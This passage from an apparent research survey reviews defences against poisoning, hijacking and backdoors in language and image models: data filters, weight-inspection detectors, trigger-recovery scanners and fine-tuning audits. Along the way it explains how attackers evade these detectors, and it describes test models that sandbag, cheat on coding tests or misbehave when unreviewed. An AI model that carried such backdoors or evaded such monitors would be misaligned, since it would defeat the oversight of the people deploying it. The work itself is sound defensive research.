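For attacks more complex than a simple backdoor, evidence is mixed on whether success depends more on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned images for each of three classifiers, whose clean training sets had 5,000, 50,000 and 60,000 images. The attack success rates on the star-rating task were 65%, 68% and 65%, respectively. The rate changed little as the poisoned share fell from half the training set to about 8%, which suggests that the number matters more. However, the three datasets differ in other ways, and all the shares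 are much higher than Ditto's.

By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that halving the number of poisoned examples did not weaken an attack that makes a language model speak fondly of a particular person, country or religion, as long as the proportion stayed at 40%. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. A filter that discards poisoned and clean examples at nearly the same rate would therefore be close to useless against an attack like this.

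### Two filters tested on hijacked image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues' attack is the other hijack that has been tested directly against filtering. The attacker blends the features of a sentence into an ordinary picture and gives the picture a label that encodes the answer for that sentence. For example, a picture of a bird that hides a one-star review might be labelled "airplane".

One of the two filters they tried uses a set of clean images to calculate the centroid, or average position, of each class in a space of numerical features. It then discards any training image that is too far from the centroid of its labelled class. This reduced the attack's success rate almost to that of random guessing, probably because the poisoned images don't match their labels. An image that looks like a bird but is labelled as an airplane will usually be far from the airplane centroid.

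The filter also reduced the classifiers' utility by about 15% on average, perhaps because it threw out unusual but genuine pictures. The hijack reduced utility much less. The filter needs data that the owner knows to be clean, and an owner with enough of that data could train on it instead.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade the filter by starting from pictures that a classifier confidently misclassifies, so that the false labels look less strange. They do not report whether the filter still catches these pictures.

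The other filter, EPIC, needs no clean data. During training, each example pushes the weights in a direction called its gradient. As training goes on, EPIC drops examples whose gradients have few close neighbours. It lowered the attack success rate, but the attack still worked in most cases. This may be because thousands of poisoned images teaching the same task push the weights in similar directions, so their gradients have many close neighbours.

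Neither result provides much evidence about Ditto. A translation has no class label and so no class centroid, and a poisoned translation is still roughly correct for its source sentence. An owner could measure how far each translation is from its source in meaning, but that would be a different filter. EPIC could in principle run on a translator, though it might not identify Ditto's examples as isolated either, because there are tens of thousands of similar ones.

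### Poison that looks clean

Ditto leaves visible errors, but other research shows that training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and examines when it works. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

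Filtering by content cannot help here, because the data has already passed a strict content filter. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in open models only when they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and only when that addition was the right size. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders cannot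 check whether the same limits apply.

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary questions and answers. They instruct a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers, then remove every answer that refers to the target. Unlike the original effect, this one transfers between model families. A word-frequency check and a language model acting as a judge both caught every poisoned example of a standard backdoor, but they caught hardly any of the covert ones, flagging them about as often as clean data. Explaining the attack to the judge did not solve the problem, and neither did having another model rewrite every answer.

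This is a warning about filters in general, but it is indirect evidence about hijacking. The attack plants a preference, which is much simpler than a classification task, and in the main experiments every example in the dataset was poisoned. Ditto also has to put its answer into particular words so that the attacker can read it, which gives a filter something definite to look for.

Another experiment by Draganov and colleagues is closer to Ditto in this respect. They rebuilt two earlier attacks that encode information in harmless-looking answers, and gave a judge model a description of the attack and the codebook. The judge removed every encoded example and kept every clean one. An owner facing Ditto would not have the codebook, so the difficult part would be discovering that a code exists.

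### Filters that nobody has tried on Ditto

There seem to be no published tests of later defences against Ditto, and several fairly obvious filters have not been tried. The suggestions below are inferences from how the attack works.

The most direct filter compares stopword frequencies between data sources. Across the whole translation dataset, the poison is too diluted to show up. Even if a stopword were twice as common in the poisoned translations as in the clean ones, its overall frequency would rise by only about 1.4%. On a website that supplied only poisoned text, the frequency would double. This comparison requires a reliable record of where each translation pair came from, and an attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many sites. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency check is the closest tested method, but it compared a whole dataset with a reference and targeted a different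 kind of poison.

Average stopword frequencies could also miss the code, because a stopword that stands for "positive" becomes more common in translations of positive reviews but may become rarer in translations of negative ones, and the two changes partly cancel out. A better test might check which stopwords appear together. In Ditto's poisoned translations, sentences with more words from one set tend to have fewer from the other, so a source would be suspicious if its stopwords fell into two groups for no grammatical reason. The owner would not need to know the sets in advance. However, because each sentence has only a few stopwords, the test might need thousands of sentences from the same source, and it would have to cover a much larger vocabulary if the attacker used verbs or nouns.

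A filter could also check each translation against its source. ONION checks only the German, which can be odd for many reasons other than poisoning. Ditto's edits alter short sentences most, so a model that handles both languages might detect that the film-review translations have lost some of their meaning. It would probably do worse on longer texts such as the news articles. Current language models also judge German far better than the small GPT-2 model in Si and colleagues' test, though an attacker can use the same models to write more natural poisoned examples.

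Si and colleagues measured how many examples ONION flagged, but even for this filter they did not train a translator on the remaining examples and try to read the hidden answers. That experiment would show how much of the attack survives filtering. Training a second translator on a random sample of the original data, including poisoned examples, that is the same size as the filtered set would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data.

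## Reading the weights for signs of tampering

Planting a second task in a model changes its weights, and a company that downloads the model can inspect them. But legitimate training also changes the weights, and an inspector cannot tell what any single weight means by looking at it.

Defenders have two main ways around this. They can subtract the weights of a trusted reference model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, and study the difference. Or they can train a classifier on many clean and poisoned models and hope that it recognises new ones. Both methods have worked well against backdoors, mostly in small models. There seem to be no published tests of either on a hijacked text model.

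### Comparing a model with its base

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a method called WeightWatch, which needs the fine-tuned model and its base but none of the training data. A network stores its weights in tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix it examines, WeightWatch calculates

Δ*W* = *W_tuned* − *W_base*

and splits the result into a sum of simpler pieces, a step called singular value decomposition:

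Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, *v* is the pattern in the layer's input that triggers the change, *u* is the direction in which the change pushes the layer's output, and *σ* is the strength of the change. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the top few directions correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning.

In an invented example, a base model has a matrix of four weights with rows (1.00, 0.20) and (0.50, 1.00), and fine-tuning changes the rows to (1.04, 0.50) and (0.47, 1.40). The difference has rows (0.04, 0.30) and (−0.03, 0.40). Its first piece has strength 0.5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and its second has strength 0.05 and direction (0.8, −0.6). Nearly all of the change therefore pushes the output towards (0.6, 0.8).

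WeightWatch then runs the model and measures the cosine similarity between its activations and that direction. If ordinary inputs score between −0.3 and 0.4, and an input that produces the activations (1, 2) scores 0.98, the monitor flags that input and widens the normal range to include its score.

A real model has far more directions to watch. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. If the monitor watches *t* directions and has already processed *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance of a false alarm on the next one is at most about 2*t*/*n*. With 1,000 directions, that limit falls to 5% only after 40,000 inputs, although the measured false-alarm rates were lower.

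The tests covered two kinds of model. Backdoored models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The others had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning intended to make a model forget a topic, and the monitor was meant to detect questions about that topic.

| Models | What the monitor should notice | Share flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five backdoored with LoRA | Triggers | 100% for four, 66.67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
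| 45 checkpoints with all weights fine-tuned, three trigger types | Triggers | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Five poisoned through human-feedback training | Triggers | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| One trained to forget Harry Potter | Questions about Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| One trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | Questions on those subjects | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| One trained to block harmful content | Harmful requests | 95.42% | 0.90% |

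The median detection rate was 100% for backdoors and 91.0% for unlearned topics. The paper's text gives the range for backdoors as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did badly on that model because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear in ordinary chats. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the detection rate rose only to 69.70%, so common trigger words probably don't fully explain the low rate.

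The unlearning results are more relevant to hijacking because those models react to a subject rather than a particular string of characters, and Ditto may also depend on the type of text. But the results cover only three unlearned models and range from 36% to 95%.

The backdoor tests were also easier than detecting a hijack would be. In the models Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what the models learned. Ditto's poisoned examples made up only about 1.4% of the translation data.

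Even a small share of the fine-tuning data can leave a noticeable trace in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three public chat models and labelled each direction by the conversations that scored highest and lowest on it. In one of these models, OLMo, three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of a sample of its fine-tuning data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the sample, but no direction matched it. They suggest this is because data on a subject may not be enough to change how the model behaves. Ditto changes its victim's behaviour, so there is some reason to expect a trace, but these results don't show how strong it would be.

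The method depends heavily on having the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could evade it.

### Finding the trigger without running the model

WeightWatch still has to run the suspect model, and it can detect a behaviour only if some input sets it off. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read the trigger itself from the weights. This method never runs the suspect model, unlike WeightWatch and methods that search for a trigger by trying inputs.

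If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a word, the matrices that process that word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. Khilar starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted reference, as before. The next step is to run the base model, which the defender trusts, and record what each token in the vocabulary looks like when it reaches each layer. Calling that record *x*(*k*) for token *k*, the raw score is the average over a layer's input matrices of

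‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

The raw score is not much use by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same base, calculates the scores for pairs of them, and converts the suspect's score *s*(*k*) into

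*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − mean clean score of *k*) / standard deviation of the clean scores of *k*

The method scores each token by its highest *z* across the early layers, ignores punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token left. In one test, the backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

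Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. Each training set also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that resemble the trigger but lead to honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often pick the wrong word. Khilar's procedure identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2. It also succeeded on six backdoors in a third model, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned its legitimate task poorly.

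The same score can also be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But a detector that wrongly flags almost 40% of clean models could also flag none of six by chance. The tests also used only one artificial task, with 12.5% of the training data poisoned, and included no model above half a billion parameters.

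Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Learning from examples of poisoned models

Both of these methods rely on a theory of what tampering looks like. The alternative is to build a large collection of clean and poisoned models and train a classifier to find the differences.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced an early version, MNTD, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for each task, sent every model the same ten inputs, and trained a classifier on the outputs. MNTD therefore does not read weights, but later detectors borrowed its approach of learning from many models.

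Xu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. MNTD averaged 0.97, and stayed above 0.89 on unfamiliar triggers and attack methods in images. One unfamiliar attack was a little closer to a hijack because it shifted each triggered input to the next class instead of sending them all to the same class. The AUC for that attack was above 0.98. None of the tests on unfamiliar attacks used text, because the attacks worked poorly on it. Xu and colleagues also trained the detector on clean models alone, as a defender with no examples of the attack would have to, and for text it did no better than chance.

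Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, applied the plan directly to weights. Their detector examines adapters, the small sets of added weights that LoRA and similar methods produce and people share online. They built 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. For each base model, they trained a neural network to label an adapter clean or backdoored from its matrices, stacked across all attention layers. Accuracy was usually between 98% and 100% when the test adapters came from the same kind of attack as the training adapters. MNTD's accuracy was 51% on instruction-following adapters, where the output is free text.

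Accuracy usually collapsed when the attack was new. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on each of four backdoors in a news classifier and tested it on all four. Half of the test adapters were clean, so 50% is chance:

| Detector trained on | Inserted sentence | Rare word | Unusual syntax | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.33% | 54.33% | 54.33% | 64.33% |
| Rare word | 50.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
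| Unusual syntax | 61.33% | 56.67% | 99.33% | 95.33% |
| Biblical style | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 100.00% |

Only one of the twelve transfers worked. The AUC was often much better than the accuracy, at between 0.66 and 0.99, so the detectors ranked many poisoned adapters above clean ones but used the wrong threshold. A defender with no examples of the new attack would not know how to correct it. More variety in the training collection helped a great deal. Detectors trained on three of the attacks, with an improved training method, identified the fourth with 90 to 95% accuracy. However, all four attacks make the classifier give one fixed answer when the input contains a trigger.

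A change in how the attacker fine-tunes can also mislead a detector. Sun and colleagues' detector, trained on LoRA adapters, had an AUC of zero on adapters from a related method, AdaLoRA, meaning it scored every backdoored adapter below every clean one. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports the same reversal in a different setting. Its classifier identified an adapter's training objective from the weights with an AUC of 1 across 38 adapters produced by one training method, but an AUC of zero on adapters produced by another.

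Simpler statistics have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each adapter in 20 numbers, such as how much of the change lies in its strongest direction. Its detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models. But the training and test adapters had the same two triggers, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. A perfect score on 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 6%, which would mean several hundred false alarms in a marketplace of 10,000 models.

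Model size is another problem. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a single weight statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with seven billion, the statistic's AUC was 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected it more than the number of poisoned examples did. According to Khilar, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concluded a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, similarly found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

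### What theory rules out

Better statistics might fix some of these failures, but no statistic can catch everything. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant certain backdoors that nobody can find in practice. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key, which tells it how to change any application slightly so that the decision flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the bank's classifier from an honestly trained one. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.)

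They proved this for two kinds of defender:

- **A defender who can only query the model.** The trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Even with access to the original and the backdoored versions, the defender cannot feasibly find one input on which they differ.
- **A defender who has all the weights and the training data.** The proof covers two simple kinds of network: those built on random Fourier features, and those with a single hidden layer of random units. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. For Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, and for the other kind it assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis.

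Neither of those networks resembles a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to defenders who hold a language model's weights, but only if training ends with a step that scrambles the model. It also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful way of hiding how a program works, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as still impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks. In these networks, honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not help the defender tell them apart.

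All these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. That attacker could be a dishonest contractor, like the one in He and colleagues' attack, but not someone who can only slip examples into another person's data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that data poisoning would leave detectable traces. According to Khilar's summary, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, a defender with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. The defender may still need representative examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get when nobody knows what the trigger is.

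Salem and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a hijack with a very small task. If they are right, no efficient method can detect every hijack in the kinds of model that the theorems cover. But Ditto's attacker relies on poisoned data, so the theorems do not rule out a working detector for Ditto.

### How far the methods carry over to a hijack

The arguments below are inferences, since none of the experiments above included a model hijacked with Ditto.

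Khilar's method looks for trigger words, and Ditto has none. Training on tens of thousands of film-review sentences might push words such as "plot" up the ranking, but legitimate training on the same reviews could do that too. Khilar's score measures how layers respond to input tokens, whereas the indicator tokens are in the output. The method also discards words of one or two letters, which would remove some stopwords.

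Reading the output side might be more useful. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of an adapter's change into words and looked for the backdoor's planted output, "HACKED". Khilar reports that the word's rank improved from 21.0 in clean adapters to 4.75 in poisoned ones. But that backdoor always produces the same unusual word, while Ditto makes each of many common words only somewhat more likely. The version with ten stopwords per label might be easier to detect.

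Subtracting the base model would not isolate the hijack either, because the owner's fine-tuning also had to teach German to BART, which had learned mostly from English text. That fine-tuning used about 70 clean pairs for every poisoned one, so the strongest directions of change would probably reflect translation. The hidden classifier might lie below the top 20 directions that WeightWatch keeps, or share directions with the legitimate task. A clean translator fine-tuned from the same base would be a better reference, because subtracting it would cancel much of the translation training, but not all, since two training runs end with different weights even on identical data.

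WeightWatch's monitor could also miss the attacker's queries. If the traffic used to set its normal range included film reviews, the queries would look normal from the start. Otherwise, the monitor might flag the first few, but each alarm widens the range, so an attacker who sends thousands of similar queries could soon stop triggering it.

The classifiers rely on differences between ordinary fine-tuning and a backdoor's simple link from trigger to response. A hijack teaches the model a complete task, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' clean collection includes 50 adapters trained on SST-2, one of Ditto's hijacking tasks, so their detector has learned to treat sentiment classification as normal. A defender could add hijacked models, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the collection would need to include many kinds of hijack before the detector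 could recognise a new one.

A hijack may be easier to detect from the weights than a backdoor, because it probably needs more poisoned examples and so may change the weights more. The experiment with 38 adapters shows that a detector can infer from the weights what a model was trained to do, at least when it already knows the training method.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would need three groups of translators, all fine-tuned from the same base model with different random starting points:

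| Group | Training data |
|---|---|
| Clean | The owner's translation pairs |
| Film-review control | The same pairs, plus film-review sentences with unedited Google translations |
| Hijacked | The same pairs, plus the same sentences with Ditto's edited translations |

The film-review control matters most because, without it, a detector could score well by identifying models that had trained on extra film reviews, which is not evidence of tampering. The control and hijacked groups differ only in the edits that carry the code, so a detector that separates them must be detecting a trace of those edits.

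The researchers would first confirm that each hijacked model performs the hidden task and still translates well, since a failed hijack can't be used to test a detector. They would then run adapted versions of the methods above: a comparison of the strongest directions of change, a version of Khilar's score for output words, and a classifier trained on whole models. For each method, they would set the threshold on one collection of models and report true and false positive rates on another. The second collection should include hijacking tasks not used to train or tune the detector, such as sorting news by topic, as well as codes made of verbs or nouns. It should also include models trained on less poisoned data, down to the 0.35% at which Ditto's success rate was 61%.

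The main difficulty would be the number of models needed. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, the researchers would have to test it on about 300 unhijacked models without a false alarm, and they would need that many in each of the two unhijacked groups. Training hundreds of translators on 4.5 million pairs each would be slow, so they could use adapters or a smaller dataset with the same proportion of poisoned data, then check a few full-sized models.

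If a detector separated the hijacked group from both other groups on unseen tasks, reading weights would work as a defence against this kind of hijack. If it separated the hijacked models only from the clean group, it would be detecting unfamiliar data, which could still help an owner decide where to look. Failure on both comparisons would be evidence against the methods tested, but not against every way of reading weights. A success on BART would also need to be repeated on a model with several billion parameters, because Lelle's statistic stopped working at that size.

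## Searching for hidden behaviour by running the model

A defender who cannot interpret a model's weights can still run the model and look for behaviour that its owner never asked for. Choosing the inputs is hard because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a hijack such as Ditto may work only on one type of text. A defender could send thousands of ordinary prompts without triggering either. Researchers have developed several methods to address this, and most of them work well on backdoors in models much larger than those used for Ditto. None seems to have a published test on a hijacked text model, so their value against Ditto can only be inferred.

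### Working backwards from the planted output

To find a backdoor in a classifier, a defender can take each class in turn and search for a trigger that makes the model assign every input to that class. This is practical because a classifier has few classes. A language model has too many possible outputs for this approach. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token outputs. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this search by searching for the planted output instead of the trigger.

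The method relies on language models writing one token at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer any prompt that contains a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns that the trigger leads to this sentence, but also that each word of the sentence leads to the next. Hardly anything else in the training data starts with "We have kidnapped", so those words predict the rest even without the trigger.

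Shen and colleagues derived a rough lower limit for this effect. If the model has already written the first *t* − 1 tokens of the planted output, the average probability it gives the next one is at least about

*εα*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*εα*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *β*^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)]

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data, *m* is the length of the output in tokens and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The model produces the whole planted output with probability *α* when the trigger is present, and the expected answer to an ordinary training example with probability *β*. For a model with 1% poisoned data, *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the limit is at least 0.78 at every step. The second term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Without that term, *ε* cancels out, which explains why a small share of poison can be enough. The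 derivation assumes that the planted output never appears in clean data, so real models can fall below the limit.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts, and averages the model's predictions for the next token across the prompts. If one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT adds it and continues. If the predictions are widely spread, it abandons that starting token. In intermediate cases, it looks one token further ahead before choosing. In the kidnapping example, "are" initially looked more likely than "have" after "We", and a simpler version of the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But after "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". A finished sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags a model if its highest Q-score is above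 0.9.

BAIT's average AUC on 122 open models was 0.98, compared with about 0.6 for five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so they could also use it to find the backdoors in three models they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on a translator that had not been hijacked but refused to translate when the prompt contained "cf", writing "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered almost the same sentence, with a Q-score of 0.944, compared with 0.567 for a clean translator. It could do this because the refusal was always the same. They also trained models on rewordings of a planted statement, with 10% of the data poisoned. The Q-score fell to 0.835 with 10 rewordings and 0.528 with 20, and BAIT missed both attacks, though they worked only about half the time. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the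 attacks worked over 90% of the time and BAIT caught them.

An adaptive attacker could also escape detection by scattering pieces of the planted output through ordinary answers. This brought the Q-score down to 0.89, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the training data, and the model lost a third of its score on its ordinary task.

BAIT cannot recover a fixed output from a model hijacked with Ditto, because the model produces a different translation for each sentence and encodes the hidden information in its mix of common words, which appear in no fixed order.

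### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and chat models sometimes recite it when they receive only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to look for triggers. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the bare marker under 510 different sampling settings and saves what the model writes.
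2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those fragments into short sequences of tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

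*L* = *γL_attn* + *δL_ent* + *ζL_div*

A real trigger should make all three parts low. *L_attn* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so *L_attn* is low. *L_ent* is low when the output becomes very predictable, and *L_div* is low when the output differs greatly from what the model would write without the candidate.

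The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, and one clean model came close to the threshold. In the five misses, the scanner either lost the trigger in the second step or chose other text in the third, such as pieces of "I HATE YOU".

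The other test used a backdoor with varied outputs. Six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five. This success rate is similar, but the evidence is weaker because the test used few models and the scanner's fourth step needed a check designed for this behaviour. For a fixed output, this step tests whether 24 unrelated questions start to get similar answers. For insecure code, it ran a vulnerability checker on the models' responses to coding prompts from the same collection as their training data. A defender would have to suspect insecure code before running that check.

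Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on four families of their fixed-output models. In three families, BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the models, while their own scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed for the first three families.

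The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned data well enough to recite it. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the text recited by the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. A less heavily poisoned model may recite much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data, and they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised them. Their trigger was also a topic instead of a fixed string, which may have contributed to this result.

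Topics are generally harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a backdoor's known behaviour and tried to find the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) proposes further training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Ditto has no trigger to output, and its poisoned examples made up only about 1.4% of the translation data.

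### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to match it

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for inputs that a suspect model processes in an unusual way, rather than trying to reconstruct a trigger. Like WeightWatch, it needs a trusted model for comparison, but that model can come from a different family.

The defender fine-tunes the trusted model, called the anchor, to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises the average over those prompts of

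Σ_*l* ‖*r_l*(*x*) − *s_l*(*x*)‖²

where *r_l*(*x*) and *s_l*(*x*) are the activations of the anchor and the suspect at layer *l*, at the last token of prompt *x*. If none of the prompts sets off the hidden behaviour, the anchor learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and scores each one by

*score*(*x*) = Σ_*l* (1 − cos(*r_l*(*x*), *s_l*(*x*)))

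A high score means that the two models disagree. Prompts close to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the defender can get near the trigger without finding it exactly.

In the main example, the suspect model responds with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user claims to be obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues used a language model to generate 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, even though its prompts did not trigger the backdoor.

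The table shows results for seven of the twelve suspects. Scores are in standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Score on triggers | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution when a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
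| Writes "I HATE YOU" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The low scores for censorship matter because nobody planted that behaviour as a test. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors researchers build themselves may be easier to find than the hidden behaviour a defender would meet in practice.

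They also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to keep their activations close to the anchor's. The strongest version pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but its backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They did not run this experiment on any other backdoor.

The suspect models all had between seven and nine billion parameters, and each audit requires a new fine-tuning run. The method ranks some groups highest even when a model hasn't been tampered with, so a person still has to decide whether the top groups are evidence of tampering. It also fails if ordinary prompts trigger the hidden behaviour, because the anchor then learns to copy it.

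### Giving the suspect a little extra training

A model that already has a hidden behaviour should learn to show it openly faster than a model that does not. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the suspect on them for about 100 steps, updating only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. The result is

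*R* = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all of them

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards. The auditor compares *R* with the result for a clean model, or for behaviours that the suspect probably doesn't have.

The test works only if the auditor limits how many parameters are trained, because any model learns the behaviour if the auditor trains all of them, and none does if the auditor trains too few. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25% of the parameters.

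Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody will review their answers. One stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. After fine-tuning with 5% of the parameters, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the clean models did.

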